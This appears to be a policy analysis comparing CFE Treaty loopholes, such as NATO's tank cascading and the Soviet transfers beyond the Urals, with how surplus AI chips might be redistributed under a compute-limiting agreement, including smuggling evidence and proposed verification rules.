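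But how much of an improvement would defeat the treaty's purpose? The American government gave the Senate a test for a related problem in 1991, in written answers published by FAS as *Additional Questions Asked by Senator Biden on the March Hearing*. Senators had asked whether a state could increase its holdings during the reduction period, and the administration replied that this would not normally count as circumvention. It might if a state brought in so much equipment that it posed an obvious threat to the balance of forces in the treaty area, because that would undermine the treaty's "object and purpose".

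Cascading passes this test fairly easily. NATO's flank members did exceed the zone's eventual tank limit in 1993, but the alliance's total was falling and the excess was gone two years later. However, the test is lenient, and it came from the government giving away the most tanks. It also measures only the balance in Europe as a whole, so it would miss a dangerous change in the balance between two neighbours.

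### Selling tanks instead of scrapping them

States could also avoid destroying surplus weapons by sending them out of Europe. This weakened the reductions more than cascading did, because the weapons still existed but didn't count toward any ceiling, and nobody had to destroy older ones in return.

The 700 M60A1 tanks that the United States gave to Egypt are the clearest American case. JTA's *U.S. Offer of Old Tanks to Egypt Worries Some Supporters of Israel* describes them as part of the American stockpile in Europe and due for destruction under the coming agreement. Egypt had to pay only for transport. GAO put their value on delivery at $148.4 million.

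The State Department's spokeswoman, Margaret Tutwiler, said that the M60s would replace Soviet-made tanks, so the number of tanks in Egypt's army would not rise. NATO made the same argument for cascading, but Egypt had no ceiling and no inspectors to hold it to the exchange. Supporters of Israel in Congress worried that the sale would set a precedent for the Soviet Union, which had to destroy three or four times as many weapons as the United States and could send them to Syria or Libya instead.

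Had the tanks still been in Europe at the signing, and with the same ceiling, the American liability would have been:

1,898 + 700 = 2,598

If Egypt's tanks left before then, the gift reduced the number the United States had to destroy or transfer by more than a quarter. Koulik and Kokoski count these tanks among those the United States would otherwise have had to destroy. They put the total sent to Egypt and several other countries at about 14 per cent of American tank holdings.

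Washington was stricter with itself about the tanks it sent to the Gulf War. Before the signing, it had moved 836 tanks from Europe to the Gulf, 220 of them as gifts to allies there. It said none would return, but it promised to count all 836 as if they were still in Europe. Without that promise, its liability would have been 1,062 tanks instead of 1,898. It does not seem to have made the same promise about the tanks for Egypt.

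After the signing, the exemption for weapons awaiting export gave states another way to keep weapons from counting toward the treaty's limits. It applied only if the exports were consistent with the state's normal practices. States had to keep the exempt weapons separate from counted ones, and a state that reported unusually large numbers for more than two years in a row had to explain why if asked.

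Czechoslovakia tested this exemption almost at once. It declared more than 5,500 items for export, although its only known firm contracts were with Syria. In the November 1990 data, which FAS reproduces, Czechoslovakia held 10,879 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces, and would have had to destroy 6,244 of them. In the revised data of February 1991, it held 5,901 and had to destroy 1,266. The export declaration probably accounts for most of the difference. The United States and other parties questioned whether exports on this scale were normal for the country, and pressed it to revise its figures. The Czechoslovak government said it needed the money.

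Bulgaria's sums show how strong that motive was. Human Rights Watch's *Arsenals on the Cheap* (1999) reports that Bulgaria expected about $2,000 from scrapping a surplus tank and $30,000 from selling it. In December 1998 it sold 140 tanks to Ethiopia and Uganda, both of which were in conflict with neighbours. At those prices, selling the tanks earned about $3.9 million more than scrapping them:

140 × ($30,000 − $2,000) = $3,920,000

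The sale came three years after the deadline for reductions, so it was not a way to avoid them. It does show what any government with a surplus faced. Better tanks fetched more. In 1993 the United States offered Egypt another 340 M60A3s, from its domestic stocks, for $129,865 each.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the treaty made conflicts elsewhere worse. The preamble doesn't address this harm, because its aims concern Europe. Sending a Bulgarian tank to Ethiopia served those aims as well as scrapping it would have.

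### The Soviet move beyond the Urals

The most equipment escaped destruction when the Soviet Union moved 57,300 items east of the Urals before the signing. The American administration told the Senate that Moscow would have had to destroy around 100,000 items if Soviet forces in the area had stayed at their mid-1988 level. The treaty and the later settlement together covered only about 36,000.

Some of this had begun with cuts that Washington welcomed. In December 1988, before the negotiations opened, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces from Soviet forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also disclosed the move, with numbers, in a letter to the US Secretary of State, James Baker, five weeks before the signing.

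According to Koulik and Kokoski, the letter divided the 20,000 tanks leaving the area into three groups. The Soviet Union had already destroyed, converted or exported 4,000, and planned to destroy or convert another 8,000. The remaining 8,000 were going to the Soviet Far East to replace ageing tanks, which the Soviet Union would then destroy. This was cascading within one army, with better tanks kept and older ones scrapped, but it took place where no inspector could check it.

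Western governments feared that the equipment could become a reserve just outside the treaty area or strengthen Soviet forces in Asia. Moscow cited the cost of destroying it, but the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* replied that Moscow had found the money to build an average of 3,400 tanks a year under Gorbachev. The CIA reported that some weapons did not reach their destinations until about a month after the signing, and that others Moscow listed as eliminated were still in the area. It put the number at about 800. This was a more serious problem than the others, because the treaty counted whatever was in the area on the day of signature. The Senate record, hosted by FAS, includes an objection that the Soviet figures were false and should not determine how much Moscow had to destroy.

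NATO was more alarmed when the Soviet Union reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that their weapons no longer counted because they now belonged to the navy. All 21 other signatories rejected this claim. If it had stood, any state could have exempted its tanks by renaming the unit that held them.

General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, went to Washington in May 1991 with orders from Gorbachev to settle the dispute. Yazov had told him that he was adamantly opposed to disarming the naval units. If the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* is right, Moiseyev's American counterpart then suggested using another loophole by moving the disputed divisions to the interior ministry. The exemption for internal security forces could then have covered the divisions' armoured combat vehicles, though not their tanks.

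The settlement of June 1991 had two parts:

- **A legally binding statement on the naval units.** The Soviet Union agreed to make reductions equal to the 3,738 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces in these units. It could take 1,492 of them east of the Urals if it destroyed or converted the same number of items there, and these did not have to be the same weapons.
- **A political pledge on the equipment already moved.** Moscow promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles east of the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised not to build new large formations with the equipment it had moved, or store it in sets ready for whole units.

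The pledge covered about a quarter of the 57,300 items, and inspectors had no right to watch the destruction. Late in 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline because it lacked money. It had destroyed 4,458 of the 14,500 items, according to figures reported by the Jamestown Foundation. The other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. According to FAS, Russia agreed to keep the hatches and engine covers open on tanks left out to weather, and to invite experts to examine the tanks before they were scrapped.

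### Did NATO apply one standard or two?

NATO's legal position was consistent. When senators asked whether the Soviet withdrawals had violated the treaty's spirit, the administration answered only that they were not illegal but had greatly reduced what Moscow would have to destroy.

There were also good reasons to treat the Soviet move as worse than cascading. A tank moved from Germany to Turkey's part of the treaty area still counted towards a ceiling, inspectors could visit it, and another tank had to be eliminated in its place. None of this applied to a tank moved to Siberia. The Soviet move also involved nearly fourteen times as many weapons as the whole NATO programme.

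The gift to Egypt is a closer parallel, and it reflects less well on NATO. Koulik and Kokoski treat the American and Soviet removals as the same loophole, since both countries moved weapons out of the area before the signing instead of destroying them. According to the inspection agency's history, some observers suspected Moscow because no other nation had moved weapons beyond its borders. The 836 tanks sent to the Gulf show that their reason was wrong. Nobody seems to have asked Washington for a pledge like Moscow's. At the same rate, Washington would have had to destroy about 175 tanks for the 700 given to Egypt. No one pressed the point because the American removals were smaller, but the same principle applies to both.

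NATO also accepted substitution when Moscow did it. The settlement let the Soviet Union destroy other weapons in place of those it had moved east, just as cascading let NATO destroy M48s in place of M60s. Neither side insisted that the best surplus weapons be destroyed.

### A judgement on each charge

**The transfers reduced destruction mainly for armoured combat vehicles.** NATO still had to destroy about as many tanks and artillery pieces as before, but it spared nearly 1,000 armoured combat vehicles without destroying others in their place. The treaty did not require the destruction of any particular vehicle, and NATO stayed under its ceiling, but sparing so many fits poorly with the treaty's aim of lowering weapon levels.

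**The most serious of the three charges is that cascading modernised armies under a treaty meant to weaken offensive capability.** It did, and NATO said so openly. In central Europe this did not harm the treaty's purpose, because the tanks left the region where an attack mattered most. On the southern flank it gave armies better means of attacking their neighbours, which the limits on numbers could not prevent. But the fault lies mainly with the treaty, which limited the number of tanks but let every party improve them.

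Cascading shifted the destruction onto NATO's obsolete weapons. This is weak evidence of bad faith, because the treaty let each state choose what to scrap, and both sides chose their worst weapons. It does mean that the number of tanks destroyed overstates how much fighting power NATO gave up.

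## Would giving surplus AI chips to permitted holders raise the same problems?

No treaty limits AI chips today. The closest equivalent is American export controls, which the US government wrote and can change at will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to dangerous AI development, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. The comparison with tanks is therefore an analogy, though the chip trade of 2025 and 2026 provides some evidence for it.

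Suppose an agreement capped the AI chips of every permitted holder, whether a state, a company or a single data centre. A holder above its cap would have to destroy its surplus or pass it on. It could pass chips to a holder below its own cap, or to one at its cap that retired the same number of older chips. NATO members passed surplus weapons to allies in both of these ways.

Giving surplus AI chips to permitted holders would raise most of the problems that cascading did. Headroom under the limits would work almost exactly as it did for tanks. The quality problem would be larger but easier to measure. Rivalry between neighbouring recipients would probably matter less, and later misuse would matter much more.

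### The same number of chips, three times the capacity

Take a recipient that is at its cap with 10,000 A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. It accepts 10,000 H100s, the model that followed in 2022, and scraps all its A100s. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, an A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second and an H100 can perform 989 trillion:

Before: 10,000 × 312 trillion = 3.12 quintillion operations per second

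After: 10,000 × 989 trillion = 9.89 quintillion operations per second

The recipient still has 10,000 chips, but its capacity has risen about 3.2 times. A cap on capacity would have prevented this. If the recipient could hold no more capacity than it started with, it could keep only about 3,155 H100s, even after scrapping every A100:

3.12 quintillion ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 3,155

Suppose the donor has 30,000 H100s and must reduce its holdings to 20,000. The table gives the two holders' combined capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

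| | Chips | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reduction | 40,000 | 33,155 |
| The donor destroys its surplus | 30,000 | 23,155 |
| Swap under a cap on the number of chips | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Swap under a cap on capacity | 23,155 | 23,155 |

Destroying the surplus cuts combined capacity by 30 per cent. If the cap counts chips, the swap cuts combined capacity by less than 10 per cent. If the cap measures capacity, the recipient has room for only 3,155 of the 10,000 surplus H100s and the donor must destroy the other 6,845, so combined capacity falls by the same 30 per cent as it would without a transfer. The recipient still gains a little because, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out, newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

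Chips can be counted in a unit that reflects their speed, because chip makers publish the speed of each model. The CFE negotiators had no comparable unit for tanks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The alleged smuggling cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) add up to about 157,000 chips but 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were newer than the H100.

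ChinaTalk cautions against relying on operations per second alone, since a chip's memory and its links to other chips also matter. The H20, which Nvidia developed for China to comply with American limits, shows the difficulty. It is slow at arithmetic but has more memory than an H100. By Epoch AI's figures, China imported almost $18 billion worth before a ban in 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100s:

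$18 billion ÷ 220,000 ≈ $82,000 per H100-equivalent

An actual H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, which would have raised the price they paid, but they may also have been paying for something that H100-equivalents don't measure. A cap on capacity would give manufacturers a reason to design more chips whose value is partly left out of that measure.

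### Headroom

A capacity cap doesn't force donors to destroy all their surplus chips when recipients are below their own caps. If donors have to shed 100,000 H100-equivalents and recipients have room for 40,000, the donors can transfer 40,000 and destroy only 60,000. NATO avoided destroying nearly 1,000 armoured combat vehicles this way.

Negotiators would probably create headroom for chips too, because most countries have few advanced chips and would be unlikely to sign an agreement that froze them at that level. At 2025 prices, filling 40,000 H100-equivalents of headroom with new H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. Much of the headroom might therefore stay empty for years, but free surplus chips would fill it sooner.

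Chips are also replaced much faster than tanks. By October 2025, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and already 3 million of the next, Blackwell. NATO's surplus came from a single round of reductions and was gone within a few years. Under a chip agreement, holders at their caps would have a new surplus whenever they upgraded, and they could keep passing down older chips until every permitted recipient had reached its cap.

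Headroom can even grow without a rule change if the cap is a proportion. A US rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) lets some chips go to China case by case. One condition is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau stay within half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The rule sets no fixed limit on the total, so if American customers bought another 100,000 of an eligible chip, the headroom for China and Macau would rise by 50,000.

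### Rivalry between recipients

Rivals would have to compare computing capacity instead of the number of chips. If two neighbouring countries each had 10,000 A100s and only one swapped them for H100s, that country would have 3.2 times the other's capacity, while their declared holdings stayed equal. Donors could guard against this by comparing the value of their gifts to each side, as American law required for Greece and Turkey. Measuring the gifts in H100-equivalents would make the comparison more precise.

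Distance matters less for chips than for tanks. A thousand tanks are a threat because they are just across the border, but a data centre is equally dangerous wherever it is. A country that falls behind its neighbour can also rent computing capacity abroad, while Greece could not realistically have done the same with tanks. So the local arms race that worried NATO's critics in 1993 seems less likely with chips.

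Rivalry between donors could be worse without group ceilings like those in the CFE Treaty. The United States and China could each give surplus chips to friendly countries, adding to the capacity available to their side. The two donors might also keep using the chips they had given away.

### Chips that leave their permitted holder

Germany had trouble finding out whether Turkey was using German-supplied armoured vehicles against the Kurds. Chips are much easier to move and hide than armoured vehicles, and there is already a large illegal trade in them.

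Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity there. Its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, and on reports about the number of dealers in China and the size of their deals. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of it, but it treats anything from 10 to 80 per cent as plausible. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

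Other evidence also suggests that controlled chips are reaching China. A study summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS (2025) considers those claims unreliable.

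Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing capacity, is the closest existing case to a permitted holder gone wrong. It won Nvidia's stamp of approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg's figures, which Epoch AI uses, show that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000:

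136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a missing chip is not necessarily in China. But enforcement was slow. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026.

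Buyers' promises have not given much protection either. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers, requires customers to promise in writing not to divert them. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). The company believes it sent that customer more servers afterwards.

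The serial numbers served the same purpose as the mirrors and spotlights that identified Germany's armoured vehicles in Turkey, but were more precise because they led to a particular shipment. However, investigators needed Chinese documents to find the serial numbers, and by then the system was already in Shanghai.

Chips are also more profitable to divert than tanks were. Controlled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and selling them there is legal. In one case, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. A recipient that got its chips free could keep nearly all of the sale price. Greece and Turkey wanted their M60s for their own armies, and they would have struggled to sell several hundred of them unnoticed.

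All this smuggling took place under export controls that China opposes. If China joined an agreement and its companies could hold some advanced chips legally, they would have less reason to buy from smugglers. But anyone at their cap who wanted more capacity would still be tempted to buy smuggled chips, and holders below their caps would have chips to sell.

### Owner, location and user

An army normally operates its own tanks, so the CFE Treaty had to cover only their owner and location, even when they were abroad, like the American tanks in Germany. Chips can also have a user who isn't their owner, because a customer can use them over the internet from anywhere.

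Megaspeed, based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing capacity from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. DayOne, also Singaporean, is expanding its data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. One customer accounted for 69 per cent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Reuters presumes this was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The figures appear in a Korean news report, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

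American rules generally allowed this kind of rental, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. The United States restricted it on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the aim was to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS 2026).

As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing capacity to certain users. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in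 trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 the sum is:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

So a data centre could provide Chinese companies with the capacity of about 758 H100s, or about 2,400 A100s, before the rule applied. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips whose use changes later, even if the holder at that point had no part in the original sale.

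An agreement that caps chips would have to specify whose cap each chip counts against. If chips counted against the country where they are located, a Chinese company could stay within its own cap and rent ten times as much computing in Malaysia. It could do the same if chips counted against their owner and the owner was Singaporean. Counting chips against the user would cover rentals, but use can change by the hour. A customer that rents 12,000 chips for one month gets as much computing as one that rents 1,000 for a year, so an annual average could hide a large training run.

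Remote use would also let donors keep using the chips they gave away. A company above its cap could give 10,000 chips to a permitted holder abroad and then rent them back. Its declared holdings would fall by 10,000, but it would keep the same computing capacity as long as it paid the rent. NATO's members never had this option, because once the United States gave Turkey an M60 tank, Turkish soldiers drove it.

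Several recipients could also combine their chips. Ten holders with 1,000 H100s each might all be under their caps while working on one task as a cluster of 10,000. Fortune (2025) reports on a note by Yardeni Research about "distributed AI", which links unused chips in homes, offices and data centres. According to the note, such networks can be slower than a single cluster but can cope better when some machines fail. Training a very large model needs fast links between chips, which are harder to provide over long distances, so scattered surplus is a smaller worry than a few big, well-connected sites.

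Remote use makes misuse easier to stop in one respect, because a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes if the operator knows who the customer is and wants to act. Germany could not take back the vehicles it had given Turkey. According to ABC News, the November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from the listed countries to identify their users.

### How long older chips stay useful

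The longer a recipient would otherwise have kept an A100 running, the more it gives up by retiring it in exchange for an H100. The evidence on how long recipients would keep A100s running changed considerably during 2026.

Large cloud companies depreciate their chips over five or six years. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years would be more realistic, and Amazon cut its own estimate for some hardware from six years to five. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* makes a similar case. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run AI models four to five times as fast as an H100, so an H100 can stop being worth its electricity while it still works. In December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, which Princeton CITP thought covered little more than running costs.

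Then rents went up. By September 2026 the H100 was at $3.28 an hour, 22 per cent more than a month earlier and about half the price of a B200, one of the Blackwell chips. The Korean report by 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, puts this down to a shortage of newer chips. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, had just signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after their launch. It had earlier let a batch of H100s again at 95 per cent of the original price, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that demand for AI models that anyone can download and run helps to keep older chips in work. (Ornn sells data on computing prices, and CoreWeave has billions invested in chips, so neither is a neutral observer.)

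The rise may not last. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

On balance, Burry's estimate of two or three years looks too short, at least when new chips are scarce. This strengthens the case for swaps, because a recipient that retires an A100 that could work until 2029 is giving up something useful. But if prices fell so far that nobody wanted A100s, a recipient could get H100s in exchange for chips it was about to throw away, much as the United States cut up M47s that it had no use for.

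But a long working life also makes any failure to destroy the older chips more serious. Someone will want to buy a supposedly retired A100 for as long as it can earn $1.35 an hour, and a chip is easier to hide and move than an M48 tank.

### The case for redistribution

The waste from destroying good chips would be much greater than the waste from destroying tanks. An M60 had almost no civilian use, although the treaty did let states turn a few tanks into bulldozers. An H100 can help to run a hospital's software or a university's research without any conversion. At September 2026 rents, one that was in use all year would have brought in:

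$3.28 × 8,760 hours ≈ $28,700

A year's rent on an H100, about $28,700, was nearly what the chip cost to buy in 2025, though the owner would have had to pay for electricity, cooling and staff out of that rent. Destroying 10,000 surplus H100s would mean giving up about $287 million a year at that price.

Passing chips on could also give more countries access to AI and a reason to join an agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls access to advanced chips a key incentive to join international institutions for AI. Under Belfield's proposal, countries without certified oversight of AI could not import the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Surplus chips would be a cheap way to provide this access.

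Donated chips would be less useful to the countries that most need them. Princeton CITP points out that anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and that the companies with all of these are mostly the ones with chips to sell. A poor country might do better with free computing time in another owner's data centre. This would also be simpler for the donor, and the chips would not have to move, but the country would depend on an owner who could cut off its access.

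A more basic difficulty is that civilian use of chips is easy to reverse. A tank that has been converted into a bulldozer takes a great deal of work to convert back, but a chip that serves a hospital during the day can train a forbidden model that night without looking any different. The civilian value of chips is therefore a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't show that a recipient will keep using them for civilian purposes.

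Whether redistribution would defeat an agreement depends on the agreement's aim. If the aim were to lower the world's total computing capacity, giving surplus chips to holders below their limits would work against it, as the spared armoured vehicles worked against the CFE Treaty's aim of lower weapons levels. If the aim were to stop any one company or country from training an extremely powerful model, spreading chips among many holders could help, provided the holders could not pool them or rent them back to the donor. The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to this second kind. It limits the size of training runs and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, but it would let chips inside those facilities keep running existing AI models. Moving surplus chips between monitored facilities would therefore do such an agreement little harm.

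## What rules could keep chip transfers from undoing a reduction?

The most detailed rules for moving AI chips are in a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

Article V of the draft covers any group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into facilities it had declared, and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where available. Companies could still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

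A country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad. The agreement's technical body would have to approve each transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Surplus and broken chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could resell their parts without permission.

The CFE Treaty, in the text that the FCDO (1993) publishes, was looser on almost every point:

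| | Draft chip agreement | CFE Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of holdings | Updated at least every 90 days | Exchanged once a year |
| Moving equipment | 14 days' notice and prior approval | No approval; a report within five days after a unit's holdings in a category changed by 10 per cent or more |
| Surplus equipment | Counts until certified destruction | Could stop counting while awaiting disposal or export |
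| Destruction | Only under oversight | By set procedures, which inspectors could watch |
| Transfers to non-members | Presumption of refusal | Allowed |
| Leaving the agreement | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up or disables its clusters | 150 days' notice, and the country keeps its weapons |

The draft's clause on surplus chips closes the largest loophole, because a holder would gain nothing by relabelling its chips. The CFE counting rules, which FAS reproduces, excluded decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal, up to a limit of 250 or 1 per cent of a state's holdings, whichever was greater. Czechoslovakia tried to exempt more than 5,500 items by declaring them for export.

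Prior approval would also reveal swaps before they happened. A regiment that exchanged 50 old tanks for 50 better ones would not have triggered the CFE Treaty's five-day report, because its total number of tanks would have stayed the same.

### What the draft leaves open

The draft limits what people do with chips, chiefly by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Its articles on training, chip clusters, production and use set no ceiling on how many chips a country or company may hold. The closest provision is a power to limit how many new chips factories make each year, with allowance for replacements and "modest expansion".

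It also gives no test for approving a transfer, beyond a presumption in favour of transfers between members. A company could send 10,000 H100s to a declared data centre abroad, and the recipient would not have to retire anything.

Other proposals have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, including this one. Four set numerical thresholds for the size of training runs or for processing speed, but not for a country's total stock. Two of the eight include caps on chip production.

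Transfers in small lots could also escape monitoring. Read literally, the 14-day rule covers any transfer of AI chips, but the commentary calls only for "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of chips outside the declared clusters. A donor could split 10,000 H100s into 625 lots of 16, each just within the limit for unmonitored chips. The draft forbids countries from breaking up clusters to avoid declaring them, but enforcing this would mean tracing 625 recipients.

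To keep transfers from undoing a reduction, an agreement would need to cap holdings and set rules on who could receive surplus chips and on what terms.

### Capacity, and the order of the exchange

The cap should measure computing capacity to avoid the CFE Treaty's mistake of counting old and new equipment alike. Inspectors would need to know the model and number of chips, but not how the owner used them.

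The draft counts a cluster once it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. A cap on total holdings could use the same test to cover chips that are slow but have a lot of memory, like the H20. However, somebody would have to rate every new chip, and manufacturers would look for whatever the rating missed.

Improving software is a bigger difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a year of better software would help a holder about as much as replacing all its A100s with the same number of H100s. The cap would have to fall every year, or the agreement would have to restrict research too, as the draft does. Either would probably be harder to negotiate than the cap itself.

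A country that receives chips should destroy its old ones before the new ones are switched on. The CFE Treaty let countries receive weapons before destroying their old ones, which allowed tanks to accumulate on NATO's flank in 1993. Under a chip agreement, inspectors could keep the new chips switched off until they had certified that the old ones were destroyed.

The cost of this rule is lost computing time. At the rents of December 2025, leaving 10,000 A100s idle for two weeks would cost about $4.5 million:

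10,000 × $1.35 × 24 hours × 14 days ≈ $4.5 million

A recipient could reduce this by working in batches, for instance destroying 1,000 A100s and then switching on 315 H100s. Inspectors would have to match the serial numbers of the destroyed chips to the register and check that the waiting chips drew no power.

The draft's clause on broken chips could let a holder raise its real capacity while staying within its cap. If a dead A100 counts as a working one, a holder can save up 1,000 dead A100s, destroy them, and gain room for 315 working H100s. Giving no credit for dead chips would be too harsh, because holders need to replace equipment that wears out. A better rule might let them replace a failed chip within a few months of reporting the failure, after which the credit would lapse.

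### Unused headroom

Headroom reduced the number of armoured combat vehicles that NATO had to destroy. The simplest way to prevent this with chips would be to cancel any headroom a holder has not used by a certain date. After that date, donors with a surplus of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to destroy all of them, even if the recipients had started with room for 40,000.

This would be hard on countries with few chips, which would lose their right to catch up. It could also encourage countries to acquire chips up to their limits before the deadline. Using holdings from a date before the negotiations began would prevent that rush, but inspectors would need reliable records of who owned what then.

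European governments later wrote looser limits in the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), which would have replaced the ceilings for two groups of states with a ceiling for each state. It never took effect because NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova.

Under this agreement, a state could have raised its ceiling only if another state lowered its own. The increase could not have exceeded 150 tanks or 250 armoured combat vehicles in five years, unless all the other parties agreed. If Turkey's ceiling for armoured combat vehicles had started at the 1,502 it held in 1990, this rule would have let it add 250 in the first five years, whereas the original treaty let it add 1,618 at once.

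The 1999 agreement also let a state move weapons from storage into active units if it cut its total ceiling by four for each one. A chip agreement could adapt this by lowering a recipient's cap by four units for each surplus unit it accepted. With headroom of 40,000, recipients could then take 8,000:

8,000 accepted + (4 × 8,000) cancelled = 40,000

The donors would have to destroy 92,000 H100-equivalents instead of 60,000, and the recipients would still get some chips. This seems a better compromise than cancelling all the headroom, although the ratio of four is arbitrary.

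### Limits for regions and recipients

A chip agreement should not exclude any territory the way the CFE Treaty excluded south-eastern Turkey. Regional limits, like the one on NATO's flanks, would be less useful for chips than limits on each recipient.

The danger is that several permitted holders combine their chips, or that they all belong to one owner. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second. A limit on recipients could use this test and add together the holdings of companies under common ownership.

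Inspectors can check cables and network equipment more easily than ownership, which companies can conceal with layers of subsidiaries. Legitimate operators would pay more, because large, well-connected data centres are usually cheaper to run than scattered ones.

Whatever the limits, chips should go only to places that inspectors can reach. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours. The technical body could refuse transfers to places where fighting or the authorities kept inspectors out.

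### Conditions on use, and users who rent

Enforcing Germany's condition that Turkey not use its armoured vehicles against the Kurds depended on journalists' photographs. Conditions on chips could be enforced physically. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe one method that they consider especially promising. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. An operator could therefore connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

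Inspectors could verify this by examining the equipment, without seeing any code. If the condition were part of the register entry, it would still apply after the recipient sold the chips. But the condition would make the chips less flexible, and it would not stop harmful uses of existing models. Scher and colleagues say they don't know how hard it would be to monitor such uses. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so this assumption looks weaker.

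A condition also has to hold after a change of government. Under the draft, a country that left would have to hand over or disable its clusters during the 12 months' notice, but a new government might refuse. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest building chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licences. But a recipient's hospitals and companies would then depend on foreign governments to keep their computers running.

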